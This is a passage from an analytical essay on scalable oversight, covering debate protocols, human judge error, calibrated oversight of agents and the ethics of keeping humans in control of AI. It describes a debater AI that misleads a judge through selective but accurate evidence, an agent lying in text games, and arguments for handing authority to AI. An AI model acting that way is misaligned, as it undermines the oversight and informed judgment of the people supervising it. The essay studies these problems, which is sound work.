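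Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that doubly-efficient debate and the single-prover method of Chen and colleagues both treat human judgments as defining what is correct. In their own model, the human can be wrong. A person reviews an AI's claim by checking parts of it, for example whether a conference schedule puts two talks in the same room at the same time. If the schedule has J requirements and breaks at least one, a requirement chosen at random is broken with probability at least 1/J. They prove that if the probability of the person making a mistake on a check is bounded, so is the probability of ever accepting a false claim. The proof covers only claims that are true or false regardless of what the reviewer thinks.

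Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that is sometimes incorrect. Their definition makes the oracle, H, always correct, so the question makes sense only if H can fail to meet some further standard. That standard is the schedule itself in the conference example, but for step 4 of the fish plan it depends on what makes a moral answer right.

### The verdict as the definition of what is right

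One possibility is that M(H) makes an answer right, so M(H) cannot be wrong. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because showing people a photograph of a dying fish before step 4 might change their answers, and would then change what was right. Philosophers who find the general idea attractive therefore usually appeal to an ideal observer, and say that an action is right if a fully informed, impartial and clear-headed person would approve of it.

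Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest a definition of this type, under which an AI is aligned when it gives the answer a person would give if she had all the knowledge in the world, were warned about each of her biases, and could think for as long as she liked. They call this reflective equilibrium, though philosophers more often use the term for what people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree.

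The argument from idealised preferences in *Safetywashing* is similar. Ordinary preferences are a bad training target because they can depend on false beliefs, manipulation or the wording of a question, whereas idealised preferences would not. The paper also lists the objection that nobody can compute idealised preferences in practice. Debate might partly answer that objection, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues mean it to reach the verdict of "extremely extensive human reflection" without anyone having to do all that reflection.

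However, the people who answer at step 4 have read one estimate and thought about it for a few minutes, so they are not ideal observers. M(H) matches what they would say after a year's thought only if whoever wrote M arranged the questions well enough, and the theorem takes M as given.

It is also unclear what an ideal observer would be like. Most people care more about mammals than about fish. Idealising their judgment should remove this preference if it is a bias and keep it if it is one of their values, but the instruction to remove biases doesn't settle which it is. Irving and Askell quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a rational agent inside "an error-prone psychological shell", and they doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people.

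They also expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing after reflection. When they do, an AI should, on this view, choose something reasonable by everyone's lights or do nothing while people deliberate further. Waiting is a sensible default for a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model, but in the case of the fish, farms go on killing them without stunning while people deliberate.

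### The verdict as evidence

Perhaps there is instead a fact about whether the suffering matters more than the 2%, and people detect it imperfectly. Irving and Askell take no position on whether anything is objectively good. They point out that, either way, nobody can yet use objective goodness as a training target. Human judgments might still be evidence of such a fact, just as witnesses' statements are evidence of a crime.

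If so, the mathematics of combining evidence applies. Suppose each of 11 judges is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least six of them are:

P(majority wrong) = Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.012

The panel therefore errs about 1% of the time, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts. Irving and Askell note that the theorem also implies the reverse, that majority voting increases error when each judge is usually wrong. If each of the 11 judges were wrong 60% of the time, the majority would be wrong 75% of the time.

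The calculation depends on the judges making different mistakes. If they all have the same bias, asking more of them doesn't help. In the middle row below, all the judges are wrong on the same 5% of questions, and their other errors are independent.

| Errors | One judge | 11 judges | 1,001 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 20% | 1.2% | almost 0% |
| Partly shared | 20% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
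| All shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle case, when all 11 judges agree, they are wrong about 26% of the time, because a shared bias can make them all give the same wrong answer. Yet when they split nine to two, the majority is almost never wrong. Real biases rarely affect everybody, so the figures shouldn't be taken literally, but they show why agreement among judges is weak evidence when the judges are alike. The judges of the fish question are alike in that all of them are human and most of them probably eat fish.

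*Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses the same problem in alignment research. It warns that recursive reward modelling and debate may not work for fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed, because neither method has a good way to combine correlated evidence.

### The verdict as a fair decision

People often accept a court ruling or election result they think is mistaken, because the procedure was fair. M(H) might have authority for the same reason if everyone affected had an equal chance of being asked and nobody slanted the questions. This view doesn't require a moral truth or an ideal observer, and it suits questions people will never agree on.

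Debate saves human effort by having an AI predict what people would say, so most of the time nobody asks them. Similarly, suppose a government cancelled an election because a perfect pollster had already worked out who would win. It would install the right winner, but few voters would feel bound by the result. Voters could agree in advance to let the pollster decide, much as taxpayers accept that inspectors check only a sample of returns. The result's authority would then come from that agreement, which would hold only if the pollster was accurate.

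The answer also depends on who is in the sample. In practice, H may be whoever a company hires to rate outputs, and it can't include the fish or people not yet born.

These views of the verdict imply different ways of treating judges who reason badly. Irving and Askell suggest training the judges, removing those who still give poor data, and perhaps giving more weight to the better ones. If judgments are evidence, these steps are sensible because they make the evidence more reliable. If the verdict's authority comes from everyone having an equal say, removing a judge denies her that say. If the standard is what people would think after reflection, training is welcome as long as it improves the judges' reasoning without teaching them what to conclude.

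The evidence view seems right for step 2 of the fish plan, since a study either has a serious flaw or does not. Fairness looks like a better basis for step 4, because a decision can be fair even if people continue to disagree. But step 4 is also where replacing people's answers with predictions most weakens the claim that the decision was fair.

### Allowing for errors nobody can locate

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, states the assumption behind the proofs as "M(H) is safe" and calls this a strong requirement on M. If people are systematically wrong about something, M has to reach a safe answer through other questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* similarly assumes "good human input", meaning that people's answers reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they are asked in debates.

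Irving tries to use a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, weighted by how often each question comes up under some distribution μ. Nobody knows which questions they get wrong, so Bob is allowed to overwrite some of the human answers.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark up to 100 of them. Whenever the debate consults people on a marked question, Bob replaces their answer with whatever he likes. If Alice's argument depends on one human answer, he marks that question and she loses. If it depends on the majority of 300 answers, of which 280 support her, he can reverse 100 and she still wins by 180 to 120. Bob can put errors wherever they would hurt Alice most, so he doesn't have to know where people's actual mistakes are. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument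 would survive any errors on a fraction ε of questions. Prover-estimator debate has a similar stability requirement.

With a realistic number of questions, Bob can't list all the ones he wants to mark. Irving therefore proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. For each question the debate reaches, the judge asks Cliff whether he rejects the human answer, then resets him so he can't adapt as he goes. The judge also tries Cliff on random questions from μ to make sure he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to think through much of the debate before it happens, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid that.

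Another difficulty is the choice of μ. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters might steer every debate into that 1%. Developers can always watch the debates to see which questions they reach, but they would still be assuming that people answer those questions well.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about AI safety and philosophy, asked in a comment on the post how anyone could measure ε when so many questions have no known answers to compare with people's. Irving suggested that developers could sometimes compare ordinary answers with those of a larger, more expert team that had more time. Or they could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", since it bases the allowance for human error on how much the system can tolerate while still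 making useful progress. The comparison with experts should work for deciding which studies are flawed. It is less useful for deciding how much fish matter, because the experts may have the same bias.

Dai also worried that Bob could mark every question relevant to the dispute, because only a tiny fraction of all questions bear on any one claim. If fewer than 1% of questions concern fish, Bob can overwrite every answer about them, and Alice can't establish anything that depends on how much fish matter. The protocol then avoids a shared bias about fish only because nobody can prove anything about them. The outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof, which the designers decide.

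### Studying the judges

Irving and Askell argue that machine-learning researchers can't answer these questions about people on their own. They think debate probably amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who changes her mind when someone points out a bias becomes less biased, while one who enjoys having her prejudices confirmed becomes more biased, because debaters learn to confirm them. They suspect that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it, but they don't know whether most people are above it.

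They proposed finding out through debates in which people play every role. In an informal trial on theoretical computer science, a lay judge chose the liar because she had misunderstood the question. The honest debater never realised this and so never corrected her. The researchers let a judge ask questions throughout the next debate, and every judge who read it identified the honest debater. One or two trials prove little, but they show how an honest debater can lose for reasons unrelated to the strength of the arguments.

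Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who reliably outperform many professionals. They couldn't rule out needing tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions to align a very capable system. The printed bounds for doubly-efficient debate also require about tens of millions of answers, but to settle a single objection.

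Such experiments need questions with known answers, which moral questions don't have. Irving and Askell suggest testing instead whether debate reduces a known bias. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers, varying only whether the name sounded white or African American, and found that the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved the jobs, but most people agree that the name should have made no difference. Researchers could therefore add a few steps of debate and see whether the gap in reply rates gets smaller.

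The same design also shows the limits of this method. Researchers could describe the same signs of pain to two groups, telling one that the animal was a fish and the other that it was a chicken. If the groups answered differently, the label would have affected their answers. But that effect would be a bias only if the species is morally irrelevant, which is what people disagree about.

UK AISI has since published a list of open problems in cognitive science inspired by the 2019 article. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight.

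### Questions that need more time

Dai objects more generally that people need philosophy to answer new kinds of question, and that philosophy is slow. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai observes that people sometimes notice when a question is unlike any they have met before and feel confused, whereas a machine-learning system would confidently apply its old training. Dai's examples include whether moral concern should extend to insects or to learning algorithms. People can resolve such confusion through philosophical reasoning, but this may take a very long time, and a debate judge may have only minutes. Dai also thinks that people who accept a bad philosophical argument are hard to talk out of it. A process that searches for persuasive arguments could therefore do lasting harm.

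Irving has suggested relying less on human judgment by formalising parts of a subject so that software can do more of the checking. Dai replies that formal theories in philosophy have a poor record. One example is decision theory, the study of what a rational agent should choose. Another is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction based on every computable explanation of the data, with more weight given to simpler ones. Dai says both looked good at first but turned out to be flawed on closer examination, and knows of no philosophical formalisation that has clearly succeeded.

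Irving thinks both theories have succeeded in the way Newton's physics has. Newton's theory is wrong at very high speeds and very small scales, but it works almost everywhere else, and physicists noticed its limits long before they had a replacement. Similarly, debaters could argue that a question lies outside the range in which a moral theory is reliable, even if the judge couldn't follow a better theory. The AI would then decline to answer. Irving accepts that this limits the system's uses, and that the limit could be fatal if competitors gained a decisive advantage by ignoring it.

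Dai objects that nobody can formally describe the range in which these philosophical theories are right. This seems to me the weak point of the analogy with physics.

Physicists can measure how fast an object is moving and compare that with the speeds at which they have tested the theory. Philosophers have no similar way to measure where a moral theory stops being reliable. For example, the rule "do what produces the most welfare" leads to sensible conclusions about vaccines but strange ones about creating enormous populations whose lives are barely worth living, and no measurement locates the boundary between the two. Irving's reply still has some force, because philosophers can at least list the cases in which a theory is known to fail.

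Another reply is that ethics may have no hidden answer for debate to find. People would then have to deliberate and decide what they want, which would be a separate task from making debate work. Separating the tasks is reasonable, but the deliberation then has to take place inside M and H, which the theorems assume as given. A commenter on Dai's *The argument from philosophical difficulty* accepts that neglecting philosophy risks losing a great deal of value, but does not accept that efforts to reach a fairly good future are doomed without much more philosophy. Dai answered that there were few other ways to solve some of the problems.

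AI might also speed up philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, grants that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable but gives reasons to think AI could do philosophy well. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats this ability as an important part of alignment. But success is hard to recognise. An episode of the podcast run by Forethought, a research organisation, discusses whether people could even tell that an AI was better than them at philosophy, and whether rejecting moral conclusions that seem weird could lock in something mediocre. Irving's plan to decline unfamiliar questions carries some of the same risk. In 1700, a filter based on ordinary opinion would, in much of the world, have rejected the abolition of slavery. The dispute is still open, and in Forethought's 2026 interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether the wisdom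 of AI systems will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

### A statistical bound around ethical scores

Debate puts the ethics into M and H and proves something about the protocol around them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* combines mathematics and ethics differently, in a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO). It limits how often an AI agent does something that its designers have defined as bad. At each step:

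1. The agent gives every available action a a score U(a) for how useful it is.
2. Several weaker overseers also score each action. Overseer i gives it qᵢ(a).
3. The designers specify a safe fallback action, a₀. The penalty for any other action is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's: Δ(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ sets how cautious it is.
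5. The system observes a loss ℓ, for example 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and changes λ by η(ℓ − α). Here α is the violation rate the designers will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose an agent in a game can either lie to a guard, which has a usefulness of 8, or tell the truth, which is the fallback and has a usefulness of 5. The overseers' scores for the two actions differ by 17 points in total. If λ is 0.1, lying comes to 8 − 0.1 × 17 = 6.3, which is more than 5, so the agent lies. If λ is 0.2, lying comes to 4.6, so the agent tells the truth.

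With α at 10% and η at 0.1, each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one violation. If violations kept happening more often than one step in ten, λ would keep rising. But above some level λ̄ the agent always chooses the fallback, which by assumption causes no loss, so λ can't rise much further. Starting from λ₀, the average loss over n steps is therefore at most

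α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, and it requires no knowledge of the agent's motives.

The researchers tested CCO on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing and betrayal. *Safetywashing* had found that more capable chat models tended to behave worse in these games, although they did better on a test of everyday moral knowledge. In the CCO experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. These are the average results for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps:

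| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The method kept violations close to the target, and at a 15% target the agent lost no reward. But someone first had to supply the ethical standard. The fallback was whichever action had the fewest violations, and the loss counted violations beyond that minimum. During play, separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, using the benchmark's categories. If that model fails to detect a subtle deception while playing, it may well also miss it while counting violations.

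The penalty also grows with an action's difference from the fallback, whether the action is better or worse. If all five overseers rate an action two points above the fallback, its penalty is 10, the same as if they all rated it two points below. This makes sense for keeping an agent cautious, but it discourages unusually kind actions as much as unusually cruel ones.

Mistakes in measuring the loss follow the same pattern as mistakes by the 11 judges. Random mistakes with a typical size of 0.2 loosen the bound, at 95% confidence, by about five percentage points after 100 steps and half a point after 10,000. Systematic mistakes of the same size can loosen it by 20 points however long the agent runs.

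Somebody also has to choose α. A target of 10% works as a budget for violations, so an agent that behaves well for long enough becomes freer to behave badly. That may be acceptable for small lies in a game. The researchers warn that CCO controls a long-run rate and is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, where a single violation could be too many.

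## Ethical reasons for keeping humans as supervisors

A debate ends with a question for a human judge, and the designers of CCO choose how many violations to tolerate. If an AI system could make these choices better than people can, its developers would need a reason to still leave them to people. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, discussed this problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He separates the technical question of how to give an AI system values from the ethical question of which values to give it. To answer the ethical question, he looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection. He doesn't think this has to wait until somebody discovers the true moral theory. Even if someone did, people would still disagree about whether it was true, and a developer who built it into a powerful system would be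 imposing it on everyone who rejected it.

Philosophers also write about "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two standard conditions for it. Tracking means the system would behave differently if the relevant people's reasons were different. Tracing means at least one person involved in designing or running the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action or to be more capable than the system.

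### Mistakes that can be undone

The argument from caution runs as follows:

1. Nobody can be certain which values are right, or that training has given an AI system the values its developers intended.
2. Once a powerful system has acted on the wrong values, some of the damage is permanent.
3. If people can stop and correct the system, it will do less permanent damage.
4. People should therefore keep the power to stop and correct it.

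In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI systems that build their successors too autonomously could advance faster than people can control them or adapt. He gave this as one reason to keep meaningful human supervision (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

The third premise depends on how well people recognise mistakes. Suppose an AI proposes an action that has a probability p of being good, with a gain of G. Otherwise it is bad, with a loss of L. A supervisor can veto it, which leaves things as they were, but she misjudges a fraction e of actions, good and bad alike. Without her, the average result is

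pG − (1 − p)L

With her, it is

p(1 − e)G − (1 − p)eL

The second figure is higher when

L/G > p/(1 − p) × e/(1 − e)

If the harm from a bad action equals the benefit from a good one, her veto helps only if she makes fewer mistakes than the AI, and a person supervising a more capable system may well make more. Her veto can still help when the harm is larger. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time and she is right only 80% of the time. The right-hand side is then 99 × 0.25, or about 25, so her veto is worth having if the harm is more than 25 times the benefit. That ratio is plausible for an experiment with a dangerous virus but not for a bus timetable. If debate reduced her error rate to 5%, the required ratio would fall to about 5, and her veto would be worth having for many more decisions.

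The calculation assumes that she misjudges bad actions no more often than good ones. If the AI has learned to make bad actions look good, she might miss 90% of them while vetoing 20% of the good ones, and the ratio would rise to 198. The calculation also assumes that a veto does no harm, which isn't true when a patient is waiting for treatment. So caution is a strong reason for human supervision where mistakes would be catastrophic and delay would do little harm, and a weak one elsewhere.

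Caution also doesn't determine who should hold the veto, since even a general planning a coup would want an AI system he could stop and correct.

### A say for the people affected

Gabriel's concern about imposing values suggests an argument from legitimacy:

1. When people disagree about values, a decision that binds them all is legitimate only if they have had a fair say in it.
2. AI systems increasingly make or shape such decisions.
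3. People have no say if the system follows its own view of what is right, or only its developer's.
4. The people affected should therefore have a say in the standards it follows.

In the post that Castro describes, Amodei similarly argued that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, under which decisions may be faster but are not legitimate.

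Some transfers of power to an AI can be legitimate. Many countries let an unelected central bank set interest rates, and a parliament could similarly let an AI system allocate donor kidneys. Citizens would have a say through parliament as long as it could take the power back. If it couldn't, later citizens would have no say in how the kidneys were allocated.

The argument also concerns the public, but the public supervises very little of today's AI. Paid raters supply many of the judgments used in training, but they follow a company's instructions, and nobody chose them to represent anyone. Company staff write those instructions and know the system best, but their employer usually gains from releasing it. Experts can best judge whether a study is flawed, but a fish biologist has no special authority on how much higher food prices matter. The remaining candidates are citizens, most of whom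 have neither the time nor the training to supervise AI.

*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) mainly criticizes current rules for assuming that people already have the awareness and judgment to oversee AI, and for doing nothing to develop either. It proposes teaching oversight at every level of education and spreading it through society instead of concentrating it in institutions. The proposal is still theoretical. It would also have to give people some power to act, because without it a citizen who notices that a system has gone wrong can't correct it.

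Experts could reasonably judge factual questions while a representative sample of citizens judges trade-offs. But dividing a question among judges can itself change the answer.

### One verdict for people who disagree

Take the plan to decide whether fish farms must stun fish before killing them. Suppose the public consists of three groups of equal size:

| Group | Do the fish suffer without stunning? | If so, is preventing it worth a 2% price rise? | Require stunning? |
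|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the public is asked the two smaller questions separately, the majority says yes to both, so the protocol's answer is that the farms must stun fish. If the public is asked the whole question, two-thirds say no. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. In a debate, Alice could argue for stunning and win whichever premise Bob disputed, although most people reject her conclusion. Even though no judge has made a mistake and no debater has lied, whoever wrote the plan decided the outcome by choosing where to split the question.

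There is a decent case for splitting in this example. Group C opposes stunning only because of a factual belief, and if the evidence shows that the belief is false, overruling the group does it no great wrong. That defence doesn't apply when both premises are about values, such as whether animals have rights and whether those rights outweigh people's livelihoods.

Training can also stop a model from giving the answers that a minority prefers. Suppose 55% of judges prefer answer X, 45% prefer answer Y, and the reward for an answer is the share of judges who prefer it. A model that always answers X gets an average reward of 0.55. A model that answers X 55% of the time and Y 45% of the time gets 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so training pushes the model towards always answering X.

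Gabriel considers several ways to find principles for people who disagree. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, where people accept the same principles, perhaps basic human rights, for different reasons. That would stop an AI from helping with a massacre, but it would leave the stunning question open. Another is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their position in society. A third is to use democratic methods such as voting, which bring back the problem of choosing the question. A protocol could instead report how opinion divides and leave the decision to a legislature. That is probably the most legitimate course for a public policy, but a company can't refer every disputed answer to a legislature while it trains a model.

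### Somebody to answer for the outcome

The argument from accountability is close to the tracing condition:

1. When an AI system harms someone, somebody should have to explain what happened and put it right.
2. Today's AI systems can't do this themselves, since they have no money to pay compensation and no legal standing.
3. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if she understood the system and could have prevented the harm.
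4. Every system therefore needs at least one person who understands it and can control it.

Courts already accept something like the second premise. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They expect more trouble when AI agents from several organisations work together. Current technical protocols can establish that someone authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the authority was valid. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties each agent to a legal person. The register is part of their own architecture, which they are promoting, but it would at least give an injured person somebody to sue.

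A more capable system makes the third premise hard to satisfy. Suppose a benefits office has a caseworker approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, she sees eight mistakes a day, and if she catches two, she signs off on the other six. The office can blame her for not vetoing those six, though nobody could have used the veto well in the time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

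Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, consider the most critical failure of oversight to be giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it, which creates an illusion of human control. Overseers can also introduce their own inaccuracies and biases. The caseworker might therefore make the decisions slightly worse while making the office look more careful.

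Baum and colleagues would hold a different person responsible. In their example, the head of a research group uses an AI agent to handle dozens of emails an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose the benefit of the agent, but an occasional look at overall patterns is too coarse to protect her commitments, such as keeping certain work confidential. So before the agent starts, she writes down its rules, its values and the conditions under which it must refer a message to her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises the rules. If the agent does harm, she must answer for it even if she wasn't at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability.

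Holding the head of the group responsible is fairer than blaming the caseworker, because the head chose to use the agent and benefits from it. It also removes the temptation to hire someone to take the blame. But if the agent is much more capable than the head, she may not be able to work out from the logs what it did. She could then apologise and pay compensation, but she couldn't explain what happened.

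### What European law requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies
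- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

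None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators postponed both dates partly because the standards that companies need were late. The first appeared only in October 2026.

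A person could carry out some of the duties for a system far more capable than herself. She can press a stop button without understanding the system's output. She can override the system just as easily, but it is harder to know when she should, and being aware of automation bias doesn't free her from it. The hardest duty is to interpret the output correctly. A radiologist can do this when an AI system marks a tumour on a scan, because she can look at the scan, but not when the system recommends a treatment based on reasoning that no doctor can follow.

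Article 14 allows for the "interpretation tools and methods available", so an overseer could presumably use critiques or a debate between models. Whether she interpreted the output correctly would depend on whether the method worked. Baum and colleagues argue that setting rules for an agent in advance may also fit the article.

Regulators will find it hard to tell real oversight from a show of it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. The benefits office could give its caseworker a training course, a screen of explanations and a stop button, and fairly claim to comply with every item on the list, even though she would still have only 72 seconds for each decision.

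### Being ruled well

Unlike the arguments so far, the argument from autonomy would lose no force if AI systems became demonstrably wise and the public voted to trust them. It holds that people have an interest in directing their own lives and societies, apart from how well things turn out, and that they stop doing so if AI systems make the decisions that matter, even if they make them well. Good results are therefore not a sufficient reason to hand those decisions over. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects on these grounds that even optimistic visions of life with superintelligent AI leave people little self-determination. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, goes further and treats human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

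People don't have to make every decision themselves to be autonomous. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. Baum and colleagues point out that the car may respond perfectly to immediate reasons, such as a pedestrian in the road, and still ignore the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. The driver loses little autonomy by handing over the braking, but a lot by handing over the plan. Many decisions are harder to divide this way. Choosing a cancer treatment, for example, is both a technical problem and a choice about how to spend what may be the last year of one's life.

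Scalable oversight may not do much for autonomy even if it works perfectly. Its mathematical successes reduce how much the judge has to read, in one protocol to a few dozen bits. Suppose a country adopts a tax reform because a judge checked one line of a 10,000-page debate. The reform may meet the public's own standards, but nobody knows why, so nobody is well placed to argue for something else. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years, even without violence, people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Reliable verdicts wouldn't prevent that, because people would also need explanations they could follow and argue with, which take much longer to read than one line.

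### A correct verdict and a misled judge

The judge may also pick up beliefs that the debate wasn't about. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater arguing this could prove it in several ways, but it chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. Everything the debater says is accurate and the verdict is correct, but the judge also forms a view on maintenance.

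Their general point is that a correct verdict rarely determines how a debater must argue for it. If several strategies win about equally often, the debater can choose among them to serve some other aim without losing noticeably more often. In the protocol for uncertain judges, it can do this by biasing its reports slightly. If it biases each report by Δ, the information revealed over T rounds grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until there is nothing left to reveal. A debater that halves its bias to avoid notice therefore needs about four times as many rounds to reveal the same amount.

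This result is about what information is available to the judge, not whether she notices it or believes anything false. Selection could still mislead her. Suppose any given fault in the bridge is three times as likely to involve rust if neglect caused the damage as if a flood did. A judge who assumes the faults she sees are a fair sample will go from even odds to 243 to 1 in favour of neglect after seeing five rusty ones. If the debater picked those five from a list of forty, she learns very little from them.

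Suppose the judge sits on the city council and later votes to dismiss the maintenance contractor. She has the formal authority and nobody has lied to her, but the debater has in effect made the decision. The other debater had no reason to object, because the cause of the damage didn't affect who won. If AI systems did this across thousands of debates, people could keep every legal power over AI while the AI shaped how they used those powers.

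Debaters can't tell judges everything, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. A more practical test is whether the judge would object if she learned how the debater had chosen its evidence. The council member surely would, but she probably wouldn't object to an engineer who showed her the five worst cracks because they were the worst.

### The November 2026 dispute

The opposing view is that better judges should decide. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that supporters of this view argue that once an AI system demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational and perhaps unethical. They compare it to self-driving cars. If statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, or not at all. Human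 supervision may also entrench human error, because a system that needs its supervisors' approval to act can't correct any prejudice they would use their veto to defend.

Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Amodei, who had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Meta's AI head, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

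Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and accused unnamed rivals of positioning themselves without changing what they build. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it. Amodei cited earlier essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his previous remarks on the topic.

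Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and calls the Axios framing uncharitable at best, since anyone who uses an AI agent already lets it make some decisions. But Mowshowitz also thinks no AI company has a better plan than a handover, and the only clear alternative is not to build superintelligence.

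Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, says much of the industry expects AI to take over from people in running society. He calls this a "silent consensus" and rejects it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he thinks people share this view because they believe a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Inevitability is a reason to prepare for a handover, but it isn't a moral reason to support one.

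The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for cars and cancer drugs, but less so for drafting a budget or designing the next generation of AI, because whoever completes those tasks also decides much of how other people will live. A borderline case appears in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which, as Mills reports, describes a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values.

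The comparison with cars works because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, and anyone can count deaths. No similar count could show that an AI system is better than people at weighing fish against food prices. We would first have to choose a standard for "better", and the people affected want a say in that choice. The case for letting better judges decide is therefore strongest where results are easy to measure, which is also where people need scalable oversight least.

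### If the supervised AI has moral status

These arguments assume that only people's interests count. If an AI system could suffer or had interests, supervision would affect it too. Developers alter its values in training and copy and reset it to run debates, and operators switch it off. The argument from legitimacy is that those affected by a decision should have a say in it, so the AI should then have one too. Asking the AI whether it can suffer or has interests wouldn't settle much, because training also shapes its reports about itself.

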